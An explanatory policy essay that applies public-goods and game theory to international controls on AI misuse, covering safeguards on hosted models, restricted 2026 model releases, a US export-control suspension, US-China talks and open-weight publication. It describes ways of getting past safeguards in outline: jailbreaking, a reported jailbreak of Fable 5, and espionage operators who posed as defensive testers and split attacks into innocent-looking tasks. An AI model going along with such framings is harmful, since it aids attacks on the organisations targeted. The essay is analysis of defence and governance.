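# Would states jointly supply controls on AI misuse?

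## Public goods, club goods and the incentive to contribute

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. A criminal might use a model to write code for breaking into a hospital's network, or a terrorist might ask it how to grow a pathogen. A misuse control is a measure that makes such use harder for a person or group.

Misuse controls take different forms. The company behind a hosted model (one that runs on the developer's or a cloud provider's computers and that users reach over the internet) can vet customers before giving them access to sensitive abilities. Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing and Singapore that works on AI safety, included "whitelists" of users vetted through know-your-customer checks as an option in its summary of a Singapore workshop. A government can keep a compute register, an official record of who holds large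 quantities of AI chips and where they are. One government can also warn another when it learns that hackers have found a way around a popular model's safeguards.

Unlike controls on misuse, a pause in training or a cap on the size of new models slows the technology for everybody, including harmless users. A government that refuses to slow its own companies may still want to keep their products away from terrorists, and some governments have said so. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reports that the Shanghai Declaration, which China's World AI Conference published in July 2024, called for preventing the misuse of AI by terrorists and for hacking.

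Much of the benefit of a misuse control goes to people who paid nothing for it. If an American company's customer check stops a group planning to attack the port of Mombasa, Kenyans are safer without having paid for the check. Many authors therefore call AI safety, or parts of it, a global public good. Economists give the term a fairly exact meaning, and they usually expect too little of such a good to be supplied. How well that expectation fits a given misuse control depends on the details of the control.

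### Rivalry and excludability

In a review of *Why Cooperate?*, the political scientist Kerry Whiteside (2009) gives the standard definition of public goods. They are "nonrival", meaning that one person's consumption leaves the good available to others, and typically "nonexcludable", meaning that a supplier who provides the good to one person cannot keep others from enjoying it. His example is a lighthouse, whose light helps every ship and is not used up by any of them.

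The two properties are independent, so they produce four types of good. Most of the examples below come from *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025), a paper by sixteen authors from the University of Oxford, Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions.

| | Suppliers can exclude others | Suppliers cannot exclude others |
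|---|---|---|
| One user leaves less for the next | Private good: an oil reserve, AI chips | Common good: ocean fish stocks |
| One user leaves as much for the next | Club good: satellite networks, academic journals | Public good: a stable climate, the eradication of a disease |

A global public good benefits all countries. Club goods, whose benefits can be limited to members, matter just as much for AI because much of what protects people from misuse is information, which is nonrival but easy to withhold. If Britain warns only its allies about a new AI-assisted attack, each ally can use the warning without making it less useful to the others, while countries outside the group get nothing.

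Britain could also have published the warning. Kaul, Conceição and colleagues stress in *Why Do Global Public Goods Matter Today?* that goods are often not innately public or private, and that societies have repeatedly moved them from one category to the other. They allow for exceptions such as sunlight, which it would be very hard to prevent anyone from enjoying. But somebody usually decides who may have the things that people make, so we should ask who makes that decision.

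Kaul and colleagues also use the term "public bad" for something harmful that spreads indiscriminately. Their list already included computer hacking, along with contagious disease and financial collapse. A misuse control aims to reduce a public bad. Doing so often supplies a public good, but a safeguard can reduce a harm for some countries and not for others. For example, a company could design its model to refuse help with attacks on targets at home and give little thought to targets abroad. Whether a control also protects outsiders is a factual question about that control, even if it is described as global.

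### Free riding, and the member who pays anyway

Free riding means benefiting from a good without helping to provide it. The economist Mancur Olson made it central to *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), where he argued that people with a common interest will often fail to act on it because each of them benefits whether or not he contributes. The argument also applies to companies and states. A company that tests its model for dangerous abilities bears the whole cost, but the reduction in danger is spread over the world and brings in no revenue. For this reason, Blomquist and colleagues expect both markets and governments acting alone to provide too little AI safety.

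Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member gains so much from the good that it would rather pay the full cost than go without. The good is then supplied even though everyone else free rides. Deflecting an asteroid is a plausible example. A large, rich country in the asteroid's path would save far more than it spent on the mission, so it has no reason to wait for a treaty.

The same could hold for parts of AI. Frontier states, meaning those whose companies build the most capable models (at present chiefly the United States and China), are also among the most attractive targets for an attacker. If the United States gains enough from its own companies' safeguards to require them whatever other states do, other countries are protected as a by-product. Blomquist and colleagues raise this possibility but caution that great powers acting separately may set standards that mainly serve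 themselves, and that their uncoordinated decisions may feed a race between them that undoes part of the benefit.

The case also shows that a good can exist worldwide without joint supply, which is provision by several states that each contribute on condition that the others do. This literature often conflates the two. When a frontier state supplies enough of the good for its own reasons, there is nothing to negotiate. An agreement is useful only where no state would supply the good alone, or where the state that would do so would supply too little.

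### How contributions combine

Economists long assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that this is one of several possibilities. Let q_i be member i's contribution and Q the resulting amount that everyone enjoys.

- Aggregate effort: Q = sum of q_i. Each country's cut in carbon emissions adds to the total cut.
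- Weakest link: Q = min q_i. A ring of dykes round a low island keeps out only as much water as its lowest stretch.
- Best shot: Q = max q_i. If ten laboratories look for a vaccine, the world needs only the best one that any of them finds.

Hirshleifer showed that free riding causes considerably milder underprovision under the weakest-link rule than under the sum, and worse underprovision under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, each member has a veto over the total, so nobody can shirk and still enjoy the good. Hirshleifer used this to explain why people behave so unselfishly in disasters, when a community's survival may depend on everyone doing their part.

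Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer had subjects choose their contributions in sequence under each of the three rules. They report that the results strongly confirm the theory, and that people free ride far less than traditional theory predicts. It is hard to say how much of this carries over to governments, because subjects in an experiment risk only a few dollars and have no military rivals.

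In *Why Cooperate?* (2007), the economist Scott Barrett extends the scheme from individuals to states, keeping the three rules and adding two further types, mutual restraint and coordination. Mutual restraint is a good that states supply by refraining from something, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Barrett describes it as "agreeing what states ought not to do". Coordination means that states gain by all doing the same thing, such as adopting a common standard. A short Carnegie Council notice about Barrett's work, also titled *Why Cooperate?* (2007), gives the examples of deflecting asteroids, eradicating polio, coordinating international time and slowing climate change. All of these are global public goods, but they pose different problems. One capable country can deflect an asteroid, while eradicating polio requires eliminating it everywhere.

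Blomquist and colleagues apply the first three rules to AI safety. They classify fundamental technical advances, such as better methods for proving mathematically that software behaves as specified, as best-shot goods. Basic monitoring in every jurisdiction where companies develop or deploy AI is a weakest-link good in their scheme. They count the joint development of safety standards as aggregate effort, by analogy with the phase-out of chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They want broad participation in this work so that developers do not move to countries with laxer rules.

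That last classification seems doubtful. If developers can move to the laxest country and sell to the world from there, the smallest contribution sets the level of protection, which is known as the weakest-link rule. The twentieth country with strict rules then adds almost nothing as long as the twenty-first has none. The mix-up is easy to make because writing a standard does draw on everyone's combined effort, and the weakest-link rule applies only when the standard is enforced. One measure can contain two goods that follow different rules, so it helps to separate them before asking what a state would do.

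### Two states, three games

A numerical example shows why the rule matters. Two states each decide whether to contribute one unit or nothing. Each unit of the resulting good is worth 6 to each state. A contribution costs 10 in the aggregate-effort case and 4 in the other two cases. Each cell shows a state's benefit minus its cost.

| Rule | Cost of a contribution | Both pay | Only one pays: the payer | Only one pays: the other state | Neither pays |
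|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | 10 | 2 each | −4 | 6 | 0 |
| Weakest link | 4 | 2 each | −4 | 0 | 0 |
| Best shot | 4 | 2 each | 2 | 6 | 0 |

Under aggregate effort, if both states contribute, they produce two units of the good, together worth 12 to each state, and each has spent 10. If only one contributes, there is one unit. The contributor has spent 10 to gain 6, and the other state has gained 6 for free.

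If the other state contributes, a state gets 6 by holding back and 2 by contributing. If the other state holds back, those payoffs fall to 0 and −4. A self-interested state therefore holds back whatever it expects the other to do, so both end up with 0 when they could each have had 2. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is what most people have in mind when they say that states underprovide public goods. Barrett (1999) notes that when states play a game only once, leaving the decision to each of them is "fatal to the collective good".

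States face this choice repeatedly. Suppose that each state contributes as long as the other always has, and stops for good after the first lapse. A state that cheats then gets 6 once and 0 from then on, while a state that keeps contributing gets 2 in every round. Let d be the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. Continuing to contribute is worth 2/(1 − d), which is at least 6 if d is at least 2/3. States that care enough about the future can therefore sustain joint supply without a world government, provided that each can see whether the other has contributed and that the threat to stop is believable. The threat is simpler with two states, where withdrawal hurts only the cheat and the state that withdraws, than with thirty, where it also hurts the twenty-eight others that kept contributing.

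In the weakest-link game, a state that contributes alone still loses 4, but the state that holds back now gets 0 because the good does not exist unless both contribute. Neither state can therefore gain by free riding. Each does better by contributing if the other does (2 rather than 0) and by holding back if the other does not (0 rather than −4). The game has two stable outcomes, one where both contribute and one where neither does, because in each case neither state would gain by changing its choice alone. Game theorists call this an assurance game, since each state wants to contribute and needs only to be sure that the other will.

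A state that puts the chance of the other's contributing at p expects 6p − 4 from contributing itself, which is above 0 only if p is greater than 2/3. The required probability rises quickly with the number of states. Among ten states, a contribution is worthwhile only if all nine others contribute, and if their decisions are independent, each of the nine has to be about 96 per cent likely to do so. Hirshleifer's result that underprovision is milder for weakest-link goods is therefore only partly reassuring. A treaty on such a good needs no punishments, since no state gains by breaking it, but it does need credible information about every government, including the least capable.

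In the best-shot game, one contribution is enough to supply the good, and a second would be wasted. A state that contributes alone still gains 2, so the pair is a privileged group in Olson's sense. But the state that does not contribute gains 6. Both states therefore want the good to exist but disagree over which of them should supply it.

If the two states cannot agree on who pays, it is possible that neither will. Suppose each pays with a probability of one third. Paying brings a certain 2 and waiting brings an average of 2 (one third of 6), so neither state gains by changing its odds. The chance that neither pays is then 2/3 × 2/3, or about 44 per cent. This chance rises with the number of possible payers, reaching about 64 per cent with ten states in the same position. This is one way to see why Hirshleifer found that underprovision is worst under the best-shot rule, even though any single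 member could afford to provide the good alone.

Many best-shot goods are supplied in practice because states are unequal. If one state gains 20 from the good and the other gains 5, everybody knows that the first will supply it. Inequality also helps with aggregate effort, but only partly. If one state's gain rises from 6 to 11 per unit and the cost stays at 10, that state now pays for a first unit whatever the other does. The other state still gains only 6 per unit, so it continues to free ride. Nobody supplies a second unit, although it would cost 10 and bring the two states a combined gain of 17.

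Barrett's two further types, mutual restraint and coordination, fit the same framework. Mutual restraint often has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, except that states give up something valuable, such as a weapon or a sale, instead of paying. In a pure coordination game, two states get 6 each if they choose the same standard and 0 if they choose different ones, so neither can gain by free riding. States may still disagree about whose standard to adopt, but once most have settled on one, the rest want to follow.

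### Who has called AI safety a global public good

The phrase "global public goods" entered AI policy in 2024, and people used it to mean several things. Chinese scholars were early to use it, in a working report titled *AI Safety as Global Public Goods*, by Wang, Jia, Zhao and others, released at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024. According to Blomquist and colleagues, the public good in that report is the capability to govern AI. Shared frameworks like those for aviation and nuclear safety let countries learn from one another's policies, and one country's use of a good rule doesn't make it less useful to others. The report covers reliability and fairness as well as safety, so its subject is much wider than misuse.

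Two months later, scientists brought the phrase to a larger audience at the third meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together Chinese and Western researchers. It took place in Venice from 6 to 8 September 2024. The organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), lists among the participants the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao and Geoffrey Hinton, and governance experts such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University. In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels placed the meeting in the tradition of the scientists who met across the Cold War divide to warn about nuclear weapons. He co-founded the Berggruen Institute, which co-hosted the event, so his enthusiasm may not be disinterested.

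IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) states that loss of human control over advanced AI, or its malicious use, could be catastrophic for all of humanity. It concludes that the "global nature of these risks" makes it necessary to recognise AI safety as a global public good. It does not address whether safety is nonrival or whether anyone could withhold it.

The conclusion does not follow, because a global danger gives everyone an interest in protection without ensuring that everyone gets it once somebody has paid for it. COVID-19 threatened every country, but vaccine doses were rival and excludable, and rich countries bought them first. Blomquist and colleagues read the Venice text more generously, crediting it with treating safety protocols and verification methods as nonrival and nonexcludable in themselves, but the text contains no argument for either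 property.

Its practical proposals are more informative than its label. The signatories want every state to adopt a minimal set of preparedness measures, including model registration and agreed warning thresholds, which is how one would approach a weakest-link problem. They also want many governments and philanthropists to finance research funds that would grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development, which is an aggregate-effort approach. They suggest that states could make access to their markets conditional on compliance, so they evidently do not expect every state to contribute voluntarily. They also ask states to treat AI safety as an area of cooperation separate from the competition over capabilities, which assumes that the two can be separated.

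Nearly the same words are also used to make a different claim, about AI itself. Bengio, who took part in Venice, also put forward the Manhattan Declaration later that month, in which 21 researchers and policy experts promote AI as a global public good. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) summarises a 2025 talk in which he said that advanced AI must be managed as a global public good and not left to market forces or geopolitical rivalry.

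These claims about access are false as descriptions, because a company can refuse anyone an account and a government can ban the export of chips. Kaul and colleagues say that societies choose what to make public, and the claims are better read as proposals to make AI public in that sense. The proposals can also conflict with protection from misuse, because giving everyone the most capable models would spread the benefits of AI but also give those models to the people whom misuse controls are meant to stop.

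### The good and the tools that supply it

The March 2025 paper by Blomquist and colleagues is the most careful of the three, partly because it examines what the label would have to mean rather than setting out to defend it. It ends with research questions instead of a policy. Its most useful idea is a distinction between a good and the tools for supplying it.

For the climate, the good is stable environmental conditions, or freedom from climate disasters, and agreements to cut emissions are tools for providing it. For AI, the good is likewise freedom from certain harms, and the tools include technical standards, testing methods and governance frameworks. The good may be nonrival and nonexcludable even when the tools are neither. Computing power, research money and skilled people are all rival and excludable. Knowledge is nonrival, but the expertise to apply it is concentrated in a few institutions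 and regions. Countries may also keep a tool private to preserve a technological lead, even where sharing it would make AI safer for everyone.

In the Mombasa example, the good is the prevention of an attack, and no one can exclude Kenyans from that benefit. The tool is the American company's system for vetting customers and spotting dangerous requests, which the company can keep to itself. If it does, a Kenyan firm that wants to run its own model has to build a similar system or go without one.

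A state that owns the tools can protect others without sharing them. It can also use them to bargain, by offering them only to states that contribute something in return. Such a club avoids the free-rider problem because outsiders don't get the benefits. Whether exclusion is wise depends on how contributions combine. The owner loses little by excluding others if one good tool in one country is enough. But if attackers can move to the least protected country and operate from there, every state the club excludes weakens the members' own defences.

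The distinction is not clear-cut. Blomquist and colleagues are unsure whether scientific understanding of AI risks is part of the good or only a means to it. They also point out that many technical safety measures are closely tied to the models' capabilities, which gives rivals a reason to withhold those measures.

They also list objections to calling safety a global public good. The label may dilute the responsibility of the handful of companies and states that create most of the risk. Companies may invest less in safety research if everyone expects them to give the results away. Poorer countries may suspect that safety requirements will slow their development. They had the same suspicion about emissions limits, which led to the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" in the climate talks. For misuse controls, the first objection is probably the most serious, because if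 two or three states can supply most of a control, describing it as the duty of 190 gives those few an excuse not to supply it.

### Four questions for any misuse control

The label "global public good" bundles several properties that can come apart. Four questions separate them.

A control on AI misuse may protect every country, or mainly the country that runs it. Who benefits depends on the form of the control as well as the amount. Kaul and colleagues point out that the procedures for managing financial crises have at times placed a heavier burden on borrowers than on lenders. Similarly, a company's list of vetted users may protect everyone while shutting out honest researchers in countries the company does not trust.

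Whether suppliers can exclude others is a separate question for the protection and for the tools. Free riding is most tempting when suppliers can withhold neither. If they can withhold the tools, a club becomes possible.

The kind of agreement states need depends on how their contributions combine. If the good depends on the sum of contributions (aggregate effort), states have to watch for cheating and respond to it. If it depends on the smallest contribution (weakest link), states need reassurance that others will do their part, and governments that cannot afford their share often need help. If it depends on the largest contribution (best shot), someone has to pay for it.

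The worked example left out what a contributor gives up against its rivals, which can overturn the other conclusions. Blomquist and colleagues describe states that hesitate to invest in safety because a competitor might put the same resources into offensive AI or economic advantage. In the best-shot game, a state that contributed alone had a payoff of 2. Suppose it also loses a competitive advantage that it values at 3. Its payoff drops to −1, so it no longer contributes alone. If both states contribute, neither loses ground and each still gets 2, but each would get at least 6 by letting the other contribute alone. The game is now a prisoner's dilemma, although one state would previously have provided the good for its own reasons. The weakest-link game changes in the same way if the rival also values the advantage at 3, because a state that holds back while the other contributes then gets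 3 instead of 0, which is more than the 2 it would get by contributing.

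## Safeguards on hosted models

The developer of a hosted model can inspect every request before answering it, and can refuse to serve a customer. These safeguards cost money and turn away paying users. A government that cares only about its own citizens might still require them if misuse could do enough harm to the country's banks and hospitals.

### How developers limit misuse

Developers first train the model to decline dangerous requests. They then add classifiers, smaller AI systems that read the user's request and the model's answer and block whichever looks harmful. Some users get past both by wording their requests in unusual ways, which is known as jailbreaking, so developers also search stored conversations for signs of misuse and ban the accounts responsible. Customer checks let a security firm that proves its identity use functions that an anonymous user cannot. Staged access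 applies the same idea to a whole model. A few trusted organisations get access first, and the public gets it later or never.

None of these measures is complete. Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, doubts that any developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

A classifier lets some dangerous requests through and blocks some harmless ones. A developer who tightens it to catch more attackers will also block more innocent users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company blocked many requests that were probably harmless on Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public on 9 June 2026. The company did this so that a user who found a small gap in the classifiers would get only routine work out of the model, such as finding simple bugs.

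This is expensive because attackers are rare, so most of the requests that a classifier blocks can be harmless. Suppose that one cybersecurity request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of attackers' requests but also blocks 5 per cent of harmless ones. It then blocks about 500 harmless requests for every dangerous one. Safeguards also need staff, and Anthropic doubled the number working on them in the month before the launch. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, a policy that it says has real costs with customers.

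### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from the public because it feared the model would make large cyberattacks more likely. It gave selected defenders access through Project Glasswing. Fortune (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and Microsoft among the first partners. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, and Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was admitting about 150 more organisations.

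OpenAI made a similar division in September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra. The version on general sale refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limits the most advanced cyber functions to a small group.

Keeping these abilities from criminals protects people everywhere, as in the Mombasa example. A classifier that blocks requests to link several software exploits into one attack blocks them wherever the target is, and a developer would have to do extra work to protect only Americans.

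Early access to Mythos Preview is a club good, and Anthropic decides who gets it. JPMorganChase can scan its own code with the model while a bank in Nairobi waits. Outsiders still get some of the benefit, because when Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, every Windows user can install the repair. But a flaw in software that only the Nairobi bank uses remains unrepaired. A published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so organisations that are slow to install updates may be in more danger for a while.

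Washington could offer other governments places in Glasswing in return for concessions, but it could not credibly threaten to drop the safeguards against criminal use, because Americans would suffer too.

### The suspension of June 2026

On 12 June, three days after Fable 5 launched, Anthropic received an export control directive from the American government that barred every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and was available only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans. Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access To Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier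 model.

The government was worried about a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated an attack. Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models and found that many less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from China, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but the government has not published its own technical argument in similar detail.

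Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. On 26 June the government allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were over 100 of them, including federal agencies. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. At that point Anthropic was still working with the government to restore its foreign partners' access to Mythos 5.

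A government can thus cut foreigners off from a hosted model within hours, but it may have to cut off its own citizens too. Excluding foreigners worked well for Mythos 5, which had a small group of users who were all known to Anthropic, but badly for a product with a very large number of public users. Identity checks would help, though Mondaq points out that companies also build these models into internal tools, so a foreign employee may use a restricted model without logging in to it.

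The directive barred foreigners from using Fable 5, but it couldn't have denied them the safety benefit if the jailbreak had been dangerous, because taking the model away from attackers would have protected Europeans and Kenyans as well. Allied governments mostly noticed the loss of access. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) appeared the next day, and Martindale (2026), in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*, reported world leaders' concern that arbitrary American rules could cut off their projects. That concern gives countries a reason to rely on models from elsewhere, which may have weaker safeguards. If enough countries do so, American safeguards will cover fewer of the world's users.

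### How large the shared threat is

The case for requiring safeguards depends on how much harm people could do without them. The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks than for biology.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, evaluated Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In some exercises, the model had to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of the expert-level exercises. No model could complete any of them before April 2025. The institute also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture. Mythos Preview captured it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

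The simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended target. But many real targets are poorly defended. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* cites experts who are especially worried about banks, because bank systems are complex, interconnected and often decades old.

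The best evidence for biology is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). The researchers gave 153 novices laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) and the internet, while the other half could use only the internet. In the LLM group, 5.2 per cent completed the core workflow, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

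The result is reassuring only up to a point, because these percentages correspond to four people in one group and five in the other, too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The LLM group did better at growing cells (68.8 per cent succeeded, against 55.3), although this difference also fell just short of significance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. LLMs could therefore have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it. The models also date from mid-2025, well before Mythos Preview.

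The two threats also differ in how much of the harm crosses borders. An attack on a Kenyan port does limited damage to the United States, so an American government thinking only of Americans would spend little to prevent it. An epidemic that starts in Kenya may reach New York within days. If the biological threat is real, national self-interest gives governments reason to provide much more of the protection the world needs.

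### Whether a frontier state would act alone

The United States may be a privileged group of one in Olson's sense, willing to require safeguards whatever other states do. The June directive is some evidence of this, because Washington accepted the disruption to its own users without asking any other country to act. But the controls lasted less than three weeks, and LBC describes them as an escalation of American efforts to hold back foreign adversaries' AI. A government with that aim might have issued the same order even if it cared little about criminals using AI.

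Some safeguards don't need a government. Anthropic says it chose its cautious settings so that it could make Fable 5's other abilities widely available, and a company whose model brought down a bank would presumably lose customers and face lawsuits. After the suspension, Anthropic promised the government early access to its most advanced models for testing, but the common standard it proposed for the industry is voluntary. It also wants regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. One reason may be that a strict company loses business to less strict competitors when it blocks harmless requests. An American law can remove that disadvantage between American companies, but not between them and Chinese ones.

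A state acting alone would probably choose safeguards that are too weak for the world as a whole. Suppose that US regulators can tighten the rules in three steps, each of which costs American companies 4. The first step prevents harm worth 10 to Americans and 10 to foreigners, the second prevents a further 5 to each, and the third a further 3 to each. The US government would not take the third step on its own, because it would cost 4 and save Americans only 3, although it would save the world 6. It would take the first two steps without an agreement, so only the third is worth negotiating over with other states.

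Safeguards may also get in the way of a state's own intelligence services. An officer trying to break into a foreign ministry's network would ask a model for much the same help as a criminal would. The American government has already reacted angrily to limits on its own use of AI. Bove recounts that earlier in 2026 the Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" because the company would not let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. That dispute was about military use, not criminal misuse, but it suggests that the American government would not accept a safeguard that also bound its own agencies.

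Safeguards on a hosted model don't have to apply to a state's own agencies, because the developer can give them a version with fewer safeguards. NDTV Profit's *Explained* counts the American government among the roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing. This makes acting alone more attractive than a treaty, because Washington can keep the full model for its agencies while denying it to foreign spies. A treaty partner would want to know about the exemption and would probably ask for the same one.

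Foreign intelligence services seem to use American models. In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, and said it had high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Its operators told the model they worked for a cybersecurity firm doing defensive tests, and they broke the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that a small number of the intrusions succeeded. It banned the accounts and warned the affected organisations. The attribution to China rests on Anthropic's own evidence, which outsiders cannot fully check.

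If Anthropic is right about GTG-1002, the case gives the United States another reason to require safeguards and China a reason to be less enthusiastic about them. It also shows that a ban has limited effect, because a state's hackers can switch to models from their own country's companies, which their government can order to serve them.

### Common rules for the United States and China

Four members of an unofficial dialogue between the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing discussed joint rules in a 2026 collection of essays. They limited the subject to non-state actors, which lets both governments talk about misuse without discussing their own hackers. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, Chan proposes common guidelines for releasing models, with shared limits on what the models may produce about cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Otherwise,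 he argues, attackers will practise "safety arbitrage" by choosing the least restrictive system in either country.

American safeguards can limit attackers even if China doesn't match them, because models differ in ability. Arbitrage is therefore not a pure weakest-link problem. Suppose that the best American model has an ability of 10, the best Chinese model 7 and the best model from anywhere else 4. Suppose also that safeguards work perfectly and attackers use the strongest model they can still use. The table shows the ability that attackers can then get.

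| | China requires no safeguards | China requires safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| The United States requires no safeguards | 10 | 10 |
| The United States requires safeguards | 7 | 4 |

American safeguards reduce what attackers can get from 10 to 7 whatever China does. Chinese safeguards achieve nothing if the American model is unprotected, but once it is protected, they reduce the figure from 7 to 4. The leading country therefore has a reason to go first, and doing so makes the other country's safeguards useful. How much a common rule adds depends on the gap between the two models. If the Chinese model had an ability of 9.5, American safeguards alone would achieve almost nothing. The Amazon jailbreak was roughly such a case, since Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. The gap was wider for the full abilities of Mythos 5, at least in June, if Anthropic was right that no other model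 matched them.

Gaps of this kind close, and when Anthropic announced Glasswing, it expected similar abilities to spread before long, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely. Acting alone therefore mostly gives the United States time to repair its software. A shared rule could extend that time, but only until a third country or a published model reaches the same level.

Common rules would also make safeguards cheaper. If Chinese companies have to refuse the same requests, a strict American company loses fewer honest customers to them, and the third step in the earlier example might cost 2 instead of 4. Washington would then take that step for its own reasons. This seems a better argument for common rules than the one about arbitrage, because it holds even if no attacker changes models.

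Cheating is a smaller problem here than in most arms control, because anyone with an account can ask a hosted model for forbidden help and see whether it refuses. This test avoids a difficulty raised by O'Hanlon, who broadly supports Chan's proposals but warns that laboratories and computers lack the large physical footprint that makes weapons easier to count. Each government could test the other's public models every week and relax its own rules if it found a lapse, which is roughly how states sustain cooperation in a repeated game. Neither could see the version that the other gives to its security services, so a rule that covers only public access is much easier to check than a rule for everyone.

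The Chinese contributors agree with Chan on the basic interest but differ on what should follow. Qi Haotian wants small, separate steps, beginning with each country adopting similar safeguards for chemical and biological requests. He also wants rules that do not hold back poorer countries, many of which are exposed to AI-enabled crime and lack the means to respond to it. Zheng Lefeng argues for restricting outsiders' access to dangerous abilities without limiting either country's own development, which makes agreement easier. He also thinks a bilateral deal is not enough, because attackers will look for the least regulated system anywhere.

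Zheng's objection concerns the remaining 4 in the table. It is a good reason to bring in other countries later but a weak reason to delay, because two governments whose companies make most of the strongest models can remove most of the danger. Qi's first step looks the most promising. Biological harm crosses borders, so each government has a direct interest in the other's safeguards. Espionage is also much less of an obstacle, because intelligence services need help with pathogens far less often than with hacking.

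China and the United States have so far agreed more on the aim of preventing AI misuse than on any rule. According to China's account of the September 2026 summit in Washington, reported in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that they could jointly prevent the misuse of AI. Before their November meeting in Shenzhen, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that some of the planned talks would cover managing misuse. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. Chan, in the same article, thought an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely" for the foreseeable future.

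The main AI result Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions. He did not mention common safeguards for public models. He thought the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American companies to stay ahead, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

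## Publishing model weights

Staying ahead of China protects Americans only while the lead lasts, and it protects them less if Chinese companies give their models away, as several do. These companies publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and alter these open-weight models.

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up most of the safeguards it could apply to a hosted model. It can no longer watch for misuse, close gaps in its safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). Users can also undo the training that makes a model decline dangerous requests. If Anthropic had published the weights of Fable 5, people would have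 gone on using their copies after the June directive. The Chinese company Z.ai acknowledged in Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that it cannot control what people do with its GLM-5.3 model once the weights are public.

This permanence weakens the threat of retaliation, which states usually rely on to sustain cooperation. A government that relaxes its rules for hosted models can tighten them again when the other side objects, but it cannot unpublish a model, so the threat works only before the release. Afterwards the two governments can bargain only over the next model, which may be more dangerous.

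### When one release undoes everyone's effort

Suppose companies in ten countries can each build a model capable of planning a serious attack. If nine countries keep their models private and the tenth lets its company publish, criminals everywhere can get one. Prevention is then a weakest-link good in its strictest form, because the tenth country's decision means the other nine countries' safeguards achieve nothing. Only a few countries' decisions matter, though, because a country without such a company has no model to withhold. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) points out that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. For now, then, a handful of companies in China largely determine what attackers can download.

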